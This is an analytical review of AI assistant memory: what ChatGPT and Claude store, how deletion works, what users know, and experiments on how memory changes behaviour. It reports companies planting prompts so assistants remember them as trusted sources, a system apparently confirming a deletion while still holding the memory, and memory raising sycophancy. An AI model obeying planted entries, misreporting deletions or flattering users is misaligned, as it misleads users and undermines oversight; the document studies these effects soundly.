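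Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 English entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but their average agreement with GPT-4o was only 74%. That figure is weaker than it sounds because, if 28% of entries contain personal data, a program that always answered "no" to whether an entry contains any would be right 72% of the time. The paper does not report whether GPT-4o tended to find too much personal data or too little, so the true share could be higher or lower than 28%.

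Names account for 41% of the entries with personal data in the smaller study, or about 11% of all its entries. Garimella found names in 14.6%, though the comparison is rough. The similar rates are mildly reassuring because two different language models labelled different people's memories, but both models could make the same errors.

OpenAI told users in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted. Yet 35% of the donors had at least one entry about health, the most common protected category. Garimella found two entries that contained working credentials, one of them a database username and password from a student's homework, and 23 that recorded medical details such as drug names and doses. These cases were a small fraction of the total, but a user who trusted the stated policy would have had a reason not to look for them. OpenAI's current page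 warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

The 52% figure for psychological content also depends on the definition. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether an entry mentioned a mental state in any of seven categories, including emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires. The model agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, so the measurement is fairly reliable. However, "desire" accounts for 73% of the psychological entries, and it covers preferences and goals as well as deep wishes. A note that someone prefers bullet points would count, as would the much more intimate entry about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family, so the result does not mean that half of all entries are intimate.

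Many of these entries are also the kind whose effects are hardest to predict. For example, one records a user's fear of failure in major career decisions, which might or might not make ChatGPT's advice on a job offer more cautious.

Someone who reads entries one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. Garimella gives the example of three notes: that a user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at a named company, and has a pregnant wife called Maria. None is remarkable alone, but together they might identify the person in a couple of searches. GPT-5 read the full list for each of the 577 users with at least three memories and rated the risk of identification. It rated 13 users (2%) as high risk and 83% as medium risk. These are only a model's ratings, and nobody tried to identify the users.

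### How far the entries follow what users said

The abstract of *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. That figure is an average word overlap, meaning the share of each entry's words that also appeared in the user's text. The average was 47% when entries were compared with the message that triggered them, 63% with the conversation so far, and 70% with earlier memories from that conversation added. It reached 84% only with the user's full history, including memories from past conversations.

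Word overlap is a poor test of whether an entry is true. "The user is a vegetarian" would score as a full match for a message saying that the user's sister is a vegetarian and the user is not. A longer history contains more words, so more of any entry will match it by chance. ChatGPT also wrote the earlier memories, so if it wrongly inferred something in March and repeated it in May, the March entry would make the May entry look well supported.

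In a separate check that gives a better idea of accuracy, GPT-4o rated how well the full history supported each entry. It classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers rated 50 of the same entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. By GPT-4o's ratings, roughly 185 of the 2,050 entries had weak support or none, an average of nearly three for each person with a memory.

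Some of those were not ChatGPT's mistakes. One user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name, presumably from the file. GPT-4o did not have access to the file when it did the rating. Another user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That's a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

An accurate memory entry may still surprise a user who has forgotten the conversation it came from. A user who remembers the conversation is more likely to anticipate a paraphrase than an inference, so the 23% of entries that went beyond a statement or paraphrase are probably the most likely to surprise users.

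Dash and colleagues also found that other models could often predict how ChatGPT would word an entry. They showed openly available models ten examples from five users, then gave the models new messages with the surrounding conversations. Two of the researchers rated 84% of the predictions they checked as very similar to the real entry. With fine-tuning (further training on such examples), the figure was 78%. Entries evidently follow regular patterns, which a person might also learn by reading enough of them. But the researchers tested messages from which ChatGPT had saved something, so the results do not show that anyone could predict when it would save. The researchers built the technique into Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users what a message might reveal and suggests another wording.

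### What the settings show and what remains after deletion

Users who want to know what an assistant currently has stored will normally start with its settings. The companies behind the two best-known assistants make different promises about how completely the settings show this. In both assistants, memories can remain after a user deletes a chat.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Is the visible memory complete? | No. The summary can omit details, for instance because they are less relevant or unsuitable for it | Yes, according to Anthropic, but searches of old chats can also inform an answer |
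| What remains when a user deletes a chat? | Any separate saved memory, and files saved to the user's library | Memory entries that came from the chat |
| What happens to the chat itself? | It disappears from view at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions | It disappears from view at once, and Anthropic deletes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions |
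| What happens when a user turns memory off? | Past chats remain, and can produce new memories if the user turns it on again | Pausing keeps the entries, while resetting deletes them permanently |

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant less likely to bring up a piece of information but leaves the source in place. A user who chose it and never saw the subject again could easily think the information had been deleted. To remove it fully, the user has to check the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, the file library and any connected apps. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* confirms that a file saved separately remains after the user deletes the chat where they uploaded it.

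If the Singapore traveller deleted the chat about the trip, a saved memory about quiet dinners might remain. Deleting only the memory would leave the chat, which ChatGPT can also use to personalise answers. The preference could return in either case, and the traveller would have to know both places where it was stored to understand why.

Some users also found ChatGPT's older list easier to control than the new summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one participant describes using saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer", meaning a set of standing instructions. A summary that the system keeps rewriting is less suited to that purpose. This is one person's experience, but it shows that a user may lose some control even when the new system remembers more.

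Claude's memory rules have changed enough that a user's knowledge of them could be out of date. In the older version, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary, usually within a day. In the current version, memory entries stay until the user deletes them. On its August 2026 help page, Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move to the new system to export their old memory by 9 September and paste the missing part back in, which they could do only if they noticed the loss.

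The rule for organisations changed in the opposite direction. In August, an owner who turned memory off for an organisation immediately deleted every member's entries. By late November, according to Anthropic, the same action left the entries in place for use if an owner turned memory back on. While memory is off, members cannot view or delete their entries in the settings, but the organisation's data exports still include them. An administrator who remembered the August rule would wrongly believe that the entries had been deleted.

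Developers keep other copies that the settings do not show. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training on them. It may keep the text of chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven years. Legal duties can also override a company's normal rules. In 2025 a court order required OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, and VentureBeat reported that some users were angry to learn of this. The order has ended, and OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion rule applies again.

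Neither company says the assistant retrieves these copies when it answers a user, so they matter more for privacy than for the knowledge gap.

### Deleted memories that seemed to return

OpenAI has presented deletion as something users control. In July 2025 Samir Ahmed, who led its personalisation team, told Axios that users could delete any memory in the settings, delete the chat it came from, or tell ChatGPT what to remember (*ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, 2025).

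That same month, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, published *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. She reports that her team tested the memory controls of several AI systems and found them unpredictable. Sometimes a system deleted a memory on request. At other times it responded as if the memory was gone, and disclosed only after further questioning that it still had the information and was suppressing it.

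If that is what happened, the user knew less after the deletion than before. A user can at least see that a listed entry exists, but a false confirmation of its deletion gives them a reason to stop looking.

The evidence is thin, however. Bogen's essay does not give the number of trials, the exact requests or a transcript. A reader who tried to reproduce the result with ChatGPT could not, and asked for more detail in the comments. Another possible explanation is that the system deleted the saved memory and then found the same fact in an old chat. Its statements to the testers about suppressing the memory do not settle the matter, because language models often describe their own workings incorrectly. *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum from a user whose deleted details kept coming back, does not establish the cause either. Experiments can separate these causes by controlling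 every place where a fact is stored.

Bogen gives a more solid example, xAI's instruction to its assistant Grok never to confirm to a user that it had changed or forgotten a memory. Bogen reads this as a way around the difficulty of guaranteeing that an AI system has forgotten something. The instruction prevents false confirmations, but users also cannot learn from Grok whether a deletion worked.

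Profiles that a system infers from behaviour are even harder to inspect. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, explain that a separate model may summarise a user's habits as a long string of numbers and select which features to keep. Even the developer can then have difficulty determining what the profile has captured, which makes it hard to show the profile to the user or let the user change it. The report describes techniques available to developers but does not establish how much any particular assistant relies on them.

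### Entries that companies tried to plant

Memories can come from third parties as well as from the user and the assistant. Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were trying to insert entries that favoured them into the memories of people's AI assistants. In a 60-day review, its security researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The prompts typically instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

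Microsoft counted attempts but did not examine users' memory stores to see how many of the entries had been saved. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The count therefore shows that companies want to influence what assistants remember, but not how often they succeed.

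Microsoft describes the manipulation as invisible and doubts that users would know how to check for it, yet it advises them to open the list of saved memories and delete anything unfamiliar. A planted entry is readable wherever the product shows a full list, but it is hard to recognise as planted. An entry that names a health website as a reliable source looks much like one the assistant might have saved after the user praised that website. Since the assistant writes most entries without being asked, users have little reason to suspect one they do not remember requesting. Knowing where an entry came from would help them more than reading its text.

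### Growth over time

The donated histories allow a rough check of the argument that review takes too long as entries accumulate. Donors with memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had about 32 entries each on average, and Garimella's users had about 16. At 10 seconds an entry, reading the whole list would take about five minutes in the first sample and under three in the second, so the number of entries was not the main obstacle for the average user. If these users understood their assistants poorly, it was more likely because they did not look at the list, could not tell what its entries did, or could not see what the assistant drew from elsewhere. A few people may still have hundreds of entries, and company agents may write far more than a chat assistant does.

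Both analyses pool all of a person's entries, whether they accumulated over three months or two years, and neither reports how the stores grew. The donated files record when each message was created, so researchers could plot each person's entry count by month. They could also check whether later entries contain more inferences than earlier ones, or depend more on what ChatGPT had already written.

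For the newer products, that calculation would require every version of the rewritten summary, or at least exports at regular intervals rather than a single one, so that researchers could see what the system had added, changed or dropped. They would still need information from the users themselves. A log of visits to the settings page could show that a user had opened it in June, but not whether they had read the entries, understood them or remembered them in November.

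## What users say they know about an assistant's memory

Researchers have to ask users what they know about an assistant's memory, because donated files show only what ChatGPT wrote about them. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users by video call, mainly about ChatGPT. The participants were aged 19 to 27 and mostly students. The researchers asked how they thought memory worked, how they used it, what worried them and what they would change. They sorted the answers into themes but did not count how many people held each view, so the study shows a range of beliefs but not how common each one is.

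Participants' understanding of the feature fell into four categories. Some believed that memory lasted for one conversation, and one said it "can only be maintained in the same dialogue window". Others thought their chats became training data for the model, and one worried about the privacy implications. Some, often those with technical experience, thought the system summarised what they typed and kept selected points, which is close to how ChatGPT's saved memories worked. Many had no clear picture, including a participant who worked in AI research but had never used the feature.

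People who mistakenly think memory ends with the chat will underestimate what the system holds. They may start a new chat to get rid of a bad instruction, even though a saved entry could carry it over. People who mistake memory for training may worry about strangers seeing their data, and may never look for the list of entries they could edit.

Some participants did not know that ChatGPT had tools for managing memory. One had turned memory on but never opened the page that lists the entries. The same person complained that ChatGPT announces when it saves a memory but "won't tell you which memory was used", and wondered whether it used all of them every time. This user could have read the saved memories but had no way to tell which ones influenced a response.

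Zhang and colleagues suggest that inferred information was perhaps the hardest to manage. Participants knew that a model could infer things they had never typed, such as their profession or location, but they could not check what it had inferred. They wanted the system to show its inferences, and one also wanted to see a confidence level for each.

The researchers acknowledge that participants sometimes confused persistent memory with the context of a single conversation. One participant complained that the model kept applying an old requirement to new code, which could have happened within one long chat. Such complaints are therefore weak evidence about the memory store.

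### How many people know about memory and its controls

For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) recruited 20 people at a large American public university, all of whom had used ChatGPT for at least a year. Even in this young, educated and experienced group, five people did not know that information could pass from one conversation to another, and eight were unfamiliar with features that control this, such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

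A larger survey had similar results. In *Cybersecurity Assessment of ChatGPT's Memory Feature*, Ghimire, Dhungana and colleagues questioned 150 people, mainly college students, and concluded that most did not know in detail how to manage memory, although some were broadly aware of it. An abstract that appears to describe the same survey, *Assessing Cybersecurity Awareness of ChatGPT's New Memory Feature*, adds that many were unaware or unsure of how the feature extracts and stores data.

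Some users outside these samples also believe that information stays in one chat. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, cite earlier research in which users assumed this about sensitive information. Their own analysis of donated histories confirms that ChatGPT saves nearly all memory entries without being asked. Users who think information stays in one chat, and who never asked ChatGPT to remember anything, have little reason to open the memory settings.

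People can also know that a control exists but misunderstand what it does. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), a study by Malki and colleagues found that people made little use of the privacy controls in chat assistants and many were wrong about what deleting their data would do.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that AI companies train models on conversations. The sample was 1,944 American adults from an online panel, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and so has an interest in the result. The question also did not cover what an assistant remembers about a particular user. But the result suggests that the participants who connected memory with training had confused two real practices rather than invented a danger.

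For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users to compare the answers ChatGPT gives different people. A questionnaire asked participants to check their memory settings and report how many entries they saw (none, one or two, three or four, or at least five). It then asked whether they had known that the feature existed. The paper includes these questions but doesn't report the participants' responses.

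The order of the questions would also have been a problem, because participants had the memory page open when they said whether they had known about it, and some might have said yes to avoid seeming ignorant. Counting the entries on the page takes no prior knowledge either. If the researchers had asked participants to estimate the number of entries before opening the page, the difference between the estimate and the count would have been a simple measure of what they knew.

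### Reactions to seeing what is stored

When researchers show people their own memory entries, surprise suggests that they expected something different. In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds. Most were unpleasantly surprised by what ChatGPT remembered about them, a reaction the researchers call a negative expectancy violation.

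Those participants also described ChatGPT's memory as more detailed, more accurate and less forgetful than human memory. They were partly wrong, because consolidation drops details and some entries have little support in what the user said. A user who expects a perfect record may be unprepared for how much the system has kept and for what it has lost.

The participants in Entezami and Endres's study reacted more mildly. Six of the 20 had no saved memories because they had disabled the feature or ChatGPT had not created any. The other 14 read their entries in private and then discussed them. They generally found the entries accurate, though several noticed some that were outdated or that recorded details from a single conversation they did not think worth keeping. One said, "The only scary thing was that it saved my DOB", and planned to delete the date of birth and to use temporary chats or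 turn memory off for some tasks.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied the conclusions a model could draw from stored facts. They built a tool that extracted facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and generated inferences about matters such as the person's relationships, habits and goals. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the results. Each then rated up to 12 inferences, half of which they had chosen and half of which the tool had selected as especially sensitive. They scored each inference from 1 to 5 on accuracy, surprise, intrusiveness, comfort and other qualities.

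Participants gave 77% of the 215 inferences an accuracy rating of 4 or 5. They were mostly comfortable with what they saw, with an average of about 4 out of 5, yet 14 of the 18 felt uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise made a large difference:

| Participants' rating of the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
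| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

Only 12 inferences were intrusive without being surprising, so the middle average is uncertain, but the interviews support the pattern. Fifteen participants said in some form that they had not expected the system to be able to reach a particular conclusion. They had typed the evidence themselves, over many conversations, without realizing what could be inferred from it.

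Some inferences were wrong. One participant pasted a job description into a chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. In another case, it treated a single request as a lasting habit.

The study shows that people can fail to anticipate what a model could conclude from their chats. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, not ChatGPT's memory, so the study does not show that ChatGPT had stored any of them. The tool also deliberately selected sensitive inferences, so the percentages do not describe a typical set.

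People sometimes know exactly what they shared and regret it later. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had wanted an AI system to forget something they had told it. The information fell into 15 categories, including some that are not on the usual lists of sensitive data, such as experiences that had left the person emotionally vulnerable. The researchers recruited people who had had this experience, so the study cannot show how common it is. Some participants may also have worried about information that the system never stored in its memory.

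### What people can report about their own knowledge

Interviews and surveys are a good way to learn what people expect and which controls they have heard of. There is little reason to doubt someone who says they have never heard of Temporary Chat, for example. People's accounts of what the system has stored are less reliable. A user who says "it knows my job and where I live" may be naming two entries out of forty, while another who says "I have no idea" might recognise nearly all forty on sight. Researchers can detect these differences only by comparing users' answers with the stored entries.

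Users can also believe they understand an assistant's memory when they do not. Xu and colleagues tested a tool that keeps chosen kinds of information out of memory, and the 15 people who tried it said they understood much better what the system would remember and why. They may well have been right, but the interviews did not test whether they could predict what the system would save.

None of these studies followed people as their assistants' memories grew, which is a more serious limitation for determining whether memory widens the gap. Entezami and Endres required a year of ChatGPT use, and Monteiro and colleagues required at least 20 uses in six months, but neither compared what the same person knew early and late. If a quarter of experienced users do not know that memory carries over between conversations, the growth of the store may not be the cause, because they may never have known.

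All of the participants in these studies were also individuals describing their own use of AI, not organisations that run agents. The findings therefore provide little evidence about a company whose staff share responsibility for an agent and may each know a different part of its memory.

### Never knowing, forgetting and misjudging

An operator's knowledge of an entry can fail in three ways:

- The operator never knew that the entry existed.
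- The operator once knew about it but has forgotten.
- The operator knows about it but misjudges its effect.

A user who is surprised by a memory entry may never have known about it, or may have forgotten it. The participant who found a date of birth in ChatGPT's memory had probably supplied it at some point, perhaps in a CV. ChatGPT may also have shown the "Updated saved memory" notice, which Dash and colleagues reproduce, in the chat when it saved the date. The participant might have missed the notice, or read it and forgotten. An interviewer could ask whether the person remembers the conversation and the notice, but people's memories of such small events are unreliable.

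Inferences are the most likely to go unnoticed from the start, because users can remember only what they told the assistant, such as details of a job application. If the product does not show its inferences, users may never have had a chance to learn of them.

In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes forgetting an instruction that an AI tool continued to follow. In 2025 Illingworth told the tool, which gathers new research, to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful writing on AI and education then began to appear as preprints and as white papers from AI companies. For months the tool left these out because of one line near the top of its memory file. It produced no error message, and the only symptom was missing papers. Colleagues kept emailing papers the tool should have found, which Illingworth took as a sign of being well connected before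 finally reading the file.

This is one person's report, and there is no independent record of what the tool missed. It is useful because the usual explanations for a knowledge gap do not apply. Illingworth had written the rule in plain language, and anyone who opened the file could have read it. The wording stayed the same, but its effect grew because the field changed. Even someone who remembered the rule might not have noticed that it now excluded some of the best work.

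Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*. Illingworth warns that a similar request, for a tool to state its rules, would not have uncovered this rule.

The website study offers possible evidence that users misjudge the effects of memory. Participants spent an hour using their own ChatGPT accounts to build personal websites. Thirteen of the 20 said that ChatGPT had personalised the result, and all 13 gave examples from the text, such as professional skills carried over from earlier work on a CV. Nobody mentioned the design or the structure of the code.

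Entezami and Endres tested whether personal information affects the websites that models build. They had two models generate 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. For personal websites, GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 100 lines of styling code for younger users and 77 for older ones. For online shops, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced an average of 5.45 files for men and 4.31 for women. A user would have difficulty noticing such differences without seeing what other people received.

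However, the experiment put the name and age in the request and used no saved memory, so it does not show that memory changed the design or code of the participants' own websites. ChatGPT gave a blue and white site to the three participants who specified no colours. Blue and white was also the most common result in the experiment, so it may have been the default for everyone. The participants may have missed an effect of memory, or memory may have had no effect.

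Users can also be wrong about whether memory will help them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected about 1,000 judgements from 87 people who compared answers that drew on their own memories with answers that did not. The personalised answers were not consistently better, and in some cases people strongly preferred the answer without their personal context. The study measured only which answers people preferred. Asking them beforehand whether memory would help would have shown whether they could predict when it would make an answer worse.

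## Experiments on behaviour after memory has built up

Researchers can measure how memory affects a system's behaviour, whether or not users notice the effect. They give a model the same task with and without stored material, or change one part of the store, and see how much the results differ.

Such experiments measure a change in behaviour, which is different from a loss of transparency. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent in March to keep every report to one page. By June the reports are a quarter of their old length, as the owner expected, so the behaviour has changed a great deal but the knowledge gap has not widened. The gap can also widen when behaviour stays the same. Suppose the owner reads a memory entry saying that the accountant needs figures in euros, and so expects the next report to use euros. If the report still uses dollars, the entry has made the owner's forecast wrong without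 changing the agent's behaviour.

None of the experiments below asked an operator to predict what the system would do, but their materials sometimes let a reader judge what someone who had read the memory store could have predicted.

### A restored description with the memory left in place

Tallam argues that an agent can change while its visible parts look the same, and ran a small test of this claim. The agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, had a written self-description with instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then received repeated requests from a user who valued speed, and decided whether to store them. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description and left the memory unchanged.

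The agent gave advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch that had not been fully checked and how to handle an odd-looking payment request. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 1 to 7. The "trained trait" in the table is how strongly the answers showed the brisk, decisive style.

| Condition | Trained trait | Bias to action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
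|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful description, no memory | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Brisk description, no memory | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Brisk description, with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Careful description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

If the self-description alone controlled the agent's style, the last row would match the first. Instead the trained trait fell only from 7.0 to 5.4. Tallam divides the part of the change that remained by the whole change:

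(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift remained. The same calculation gives 0.65 for the bias to action and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty, so the agent recovered almost none of its earlier caution.

Tallam calls the result preliminary, and the numbers are fragile. Each is an average over five tasks, so a change of one point on one task would move the ratio by 0.04. The trait reached 7.0, the top of the scale, before the agent had any memory, so a higher limit might have produced a higher peak and a smaller surviving share. The experiment has one author and tested one small model, using a judge from the same model family. The judge could also see the agent's current self-description while scoring, which may have influenced its ratings.

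The experiment also had no comparison agent that kept the careful description throughout and received the same requests for speed. One request asked the agent to remember that for this team "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent that had never had the brisk description might also have stored this and scored 5.4. In that case the 0.68 would mostly measure how well the agent followed a user's instructions.

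An operator who checked only the restored self-description would expect a score near 2.0 and be wrong by 3.4 points. One who opened the memory would find the user's requests stored in plain English and correctly expect brisk advice. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to judge an agent by its character file, but it gives little reason to think that memory cannot be understood. Predicting the advice from memory would be harder if consolidation had reduced the requests to "prefers brief answers", because few people would connect that phrase with advice to install a risky patch.

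### Agreement with the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real people's chat histories to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or reflect their views back at them. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, recruited American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The 38 people in the analysis sent an average of 90 queries each, on about ten days.

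The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation, so it built up a long context rather than a memory store. To imitate a store, the researchers also condensed the histories into user memory profiles similar to those commercial assistants keep. They then had five models answer requests for personal advice under several conditions: with no context, with a participant's conversation, with a participant's memory profile, and with an artificial conversation not taken from any user.

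The measure of agreement came from earlier work based on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A judge model counts an answer as agreement if it mentions no wrongdoing by the person asking.

Memory profiles raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini. These were the largest increases for those three models. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the participants' conversations, but the profiles did not significantly change its answers. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

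The same profile could therefore make one assistant much more agreeable and leave another unchanged. A user who had learned how memory affected one model would have to learn its effects again after switching to another, even if every entry transferred intact.

The artificial conversations contained nothing about the participant, yet they made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable. So at least part of the effect can come from the presence of earlier conversation, whatever it contains. An operator who searched the memory store for the entry responsible might find none, because no single entry caused the change. Better labels on the entries would not make this influence traceable.

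In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini explained political topics with and without a participant's history, and the participants rated how closely each version reflected their views. With the history, the explanations moved towards a participant's views only where the model had inferred those views correctly, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Participants said that GPT-4.1 mini understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases (about 27 people) and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45% (about 17).

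Here actual users judged the answers, but only afterwards and with both versions available. They rated the two versions differently about half the time. In everyday use, each user would have seen only one explanation, and an explanation that matches the reader's opinions can easily be mistaken for a neutral one.

The study is also limited as evidence about particular products, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote the chatbot's half of every conversation and the other models were given that history. If the users had spent the two weeks talking to Claude or Gemini, they might have asked different questions and received different answers.

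### Preferences that a system recalls and ignores

Both of those experiments found that stored material affected more than a reader might expect, but it can also affect less. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, gave 16 systems conversations with 50 invented people and then tested each of 1,000 preferences twice. One test asked for the preference directly, as in "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other did not mention the preference but set a task where it should matter, such as suggesting a place for a spring picnic. The tests ran in separate sessions so that the first could not remind the system of the preference before the second.

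The systems often recalled a preference but failed to act on it. GPT-4o with the full conversation history recalled 99.0% of the preferences people had stated directly, but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled, or about 375 out of 990. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9% of those.

Dedicated memory software did better than a small model reading the whole history. GPT-4o mini by itself acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled, averaged over three ways of expressing them. With Mem0, which extracts separate facts from conversations, the same model reached 54.6%. The counts for Mem0 show how much depended on the way the preference first came up:

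| How the preference came up | Recalled, out of 1,000 | Recalled but not acted on | Share of recalled preferences acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user stated it directly | 977 | 273 | 72% |
| The user mentioned it in passing, for example in an email to be polished | 309 | 168 | 46% |
| The system had to infer it from behaviour | 523 | 281 | 46% |

A careful user might well check an assistant's memory by asking it a question, much like the first test here. If Mem0 correctly reported an allergy that the user had once mentioned in passing, the chance that it would also account for the allergy when planning a picnic was slightly below 50%. A user who saw the correct answer would probably overestimate that chance.

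Reading the store directly carries a similar risk. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an assistant correctly saves a user's peanut allergy but later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. The entry is true, readable and relevant, but most people would predict the wrong behaviour from it. The systems used health preferences least often of any type, followed by preferences about therapy and emotions, although they recalled the therapy preferences best.

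To find the source of the failures, the researchers took all 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but failed to apply it. They first added the original passage of conversation to the model's input. This fixed 31% of the cases, so retrieval had failed to supply the right passage in those cases. They then added the preference itself as a plain statement, which fixed another 53%. In the remaining 16%, about 117 cases, the model did not use the preference even when it was stated in the input.

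A display of the retrieved entries would reveal a retrieval failure. But if the model retrieved a preference, such as one based on an allergy, and didn't use it, the display would still list the allergy among the sources of the answer, and the user would reasonably conclude that the assistant had taken it into account.

The exact rates are a poor guide to current assistants, because all the memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, and the users were synthetic. GPT-5 judged the answers, and human checks of 200 verdicts agreed well with it. It compared each answer with one from the same model without memory, and passed it only if it took better account of the user's preference. If both answers suggested an indoor picnic, the system might have failed even if its user would have found the answer acceptable. However, the researchers expect real histories to make the problem worse,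 because they contain more noise and contradictions.

### Notes that never reach the task

A stored lesson can also go unused because the agent does not open it. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) includes tests in which Claude answers questions about a database. According to 机器之心, each question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over. After each answer, Claude learns the correct one and can write notes for later questions.

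Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while the later Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes and check its guesses, its score almost doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 under more explicit instructions. The instruction made the agent use a memory folder it could already access. Before that, an operator who read the folder would have overestimated how much information the agent was using.

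Automatic retrieval can have the same result. Lorica describes a test from Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which puzzles recur and an agent can learn from earlier attempts. One system had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle, but it loaded only six entries, chosen before it saw the task. The right rule was among them 40 of 154 times, or 26%. Anyone who inspected the store would have found a complete set of rules and no sign that the agent was working without the one it needed about three-quarters of the time.

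A programmer's experience suggests that this happens outside benchmarks too. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a Claude agent that saved a note after each failure and then repeated the failure; one bug occurred five times. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't establish whether the agent failed to read the notes or read them and didn't apply them. In either case, the operator would see a growing list of lessons and no change in behaviour.

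These failures seem to conflict with Tallam's result, where a few stored requests had a large effect. The kind of entry may explain the difference. The model can apply a general preference for speed without linking it to the task, but a stored pollen allergy affects its answer about a picnic only if it links picnics to pollen. If this explanation is right, operators will tend to underestimate the effects of general entries and overestimate those of specific ones.

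### 413 files and ten files

The size of a memory store also varies with the model that writes it. Anthropic let Claude models play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes and compared two of them after about 10,000 steps. Badges, which a player wins by beating certain opponents, measure progress. The older model, Sonnet 3.7, had won one badge and written 413 files in 225 folders. Fable 5 had won four badges and, by 机器之心's count, written nine files in two folders. Other reports say ten files because they include global.md, which sits at the top level.

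*Аналіз минулого досвіду* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the experiment, also gives the length of each memory store, about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5. At 1,200 characters a minute, a person would need more than 13 hours to read the first and 36 minutes for the second.

Sonnet 3.7 had created a file for each battle, item and character it met. Much of this soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its effort on its notes. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

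Fable 5 left out of its notes what the screen already showed, such as its position and money. It kept strategies, routes and current goals, and global.md also held its rules for using the memory. Someone reading that file would learn what the agent intended to do next, which is more useful for predicting its behaviour than a record of where it had been. The later Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

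The two models differ in much more than their notes, so the experiment does not show that a small memory causes better play. A fair test would run the same model with each store. The experiment does weaken the assumption that more experience must mean more to read, because after ten thousand steps the more capable model had written a store that an operator could read in one short sitting.

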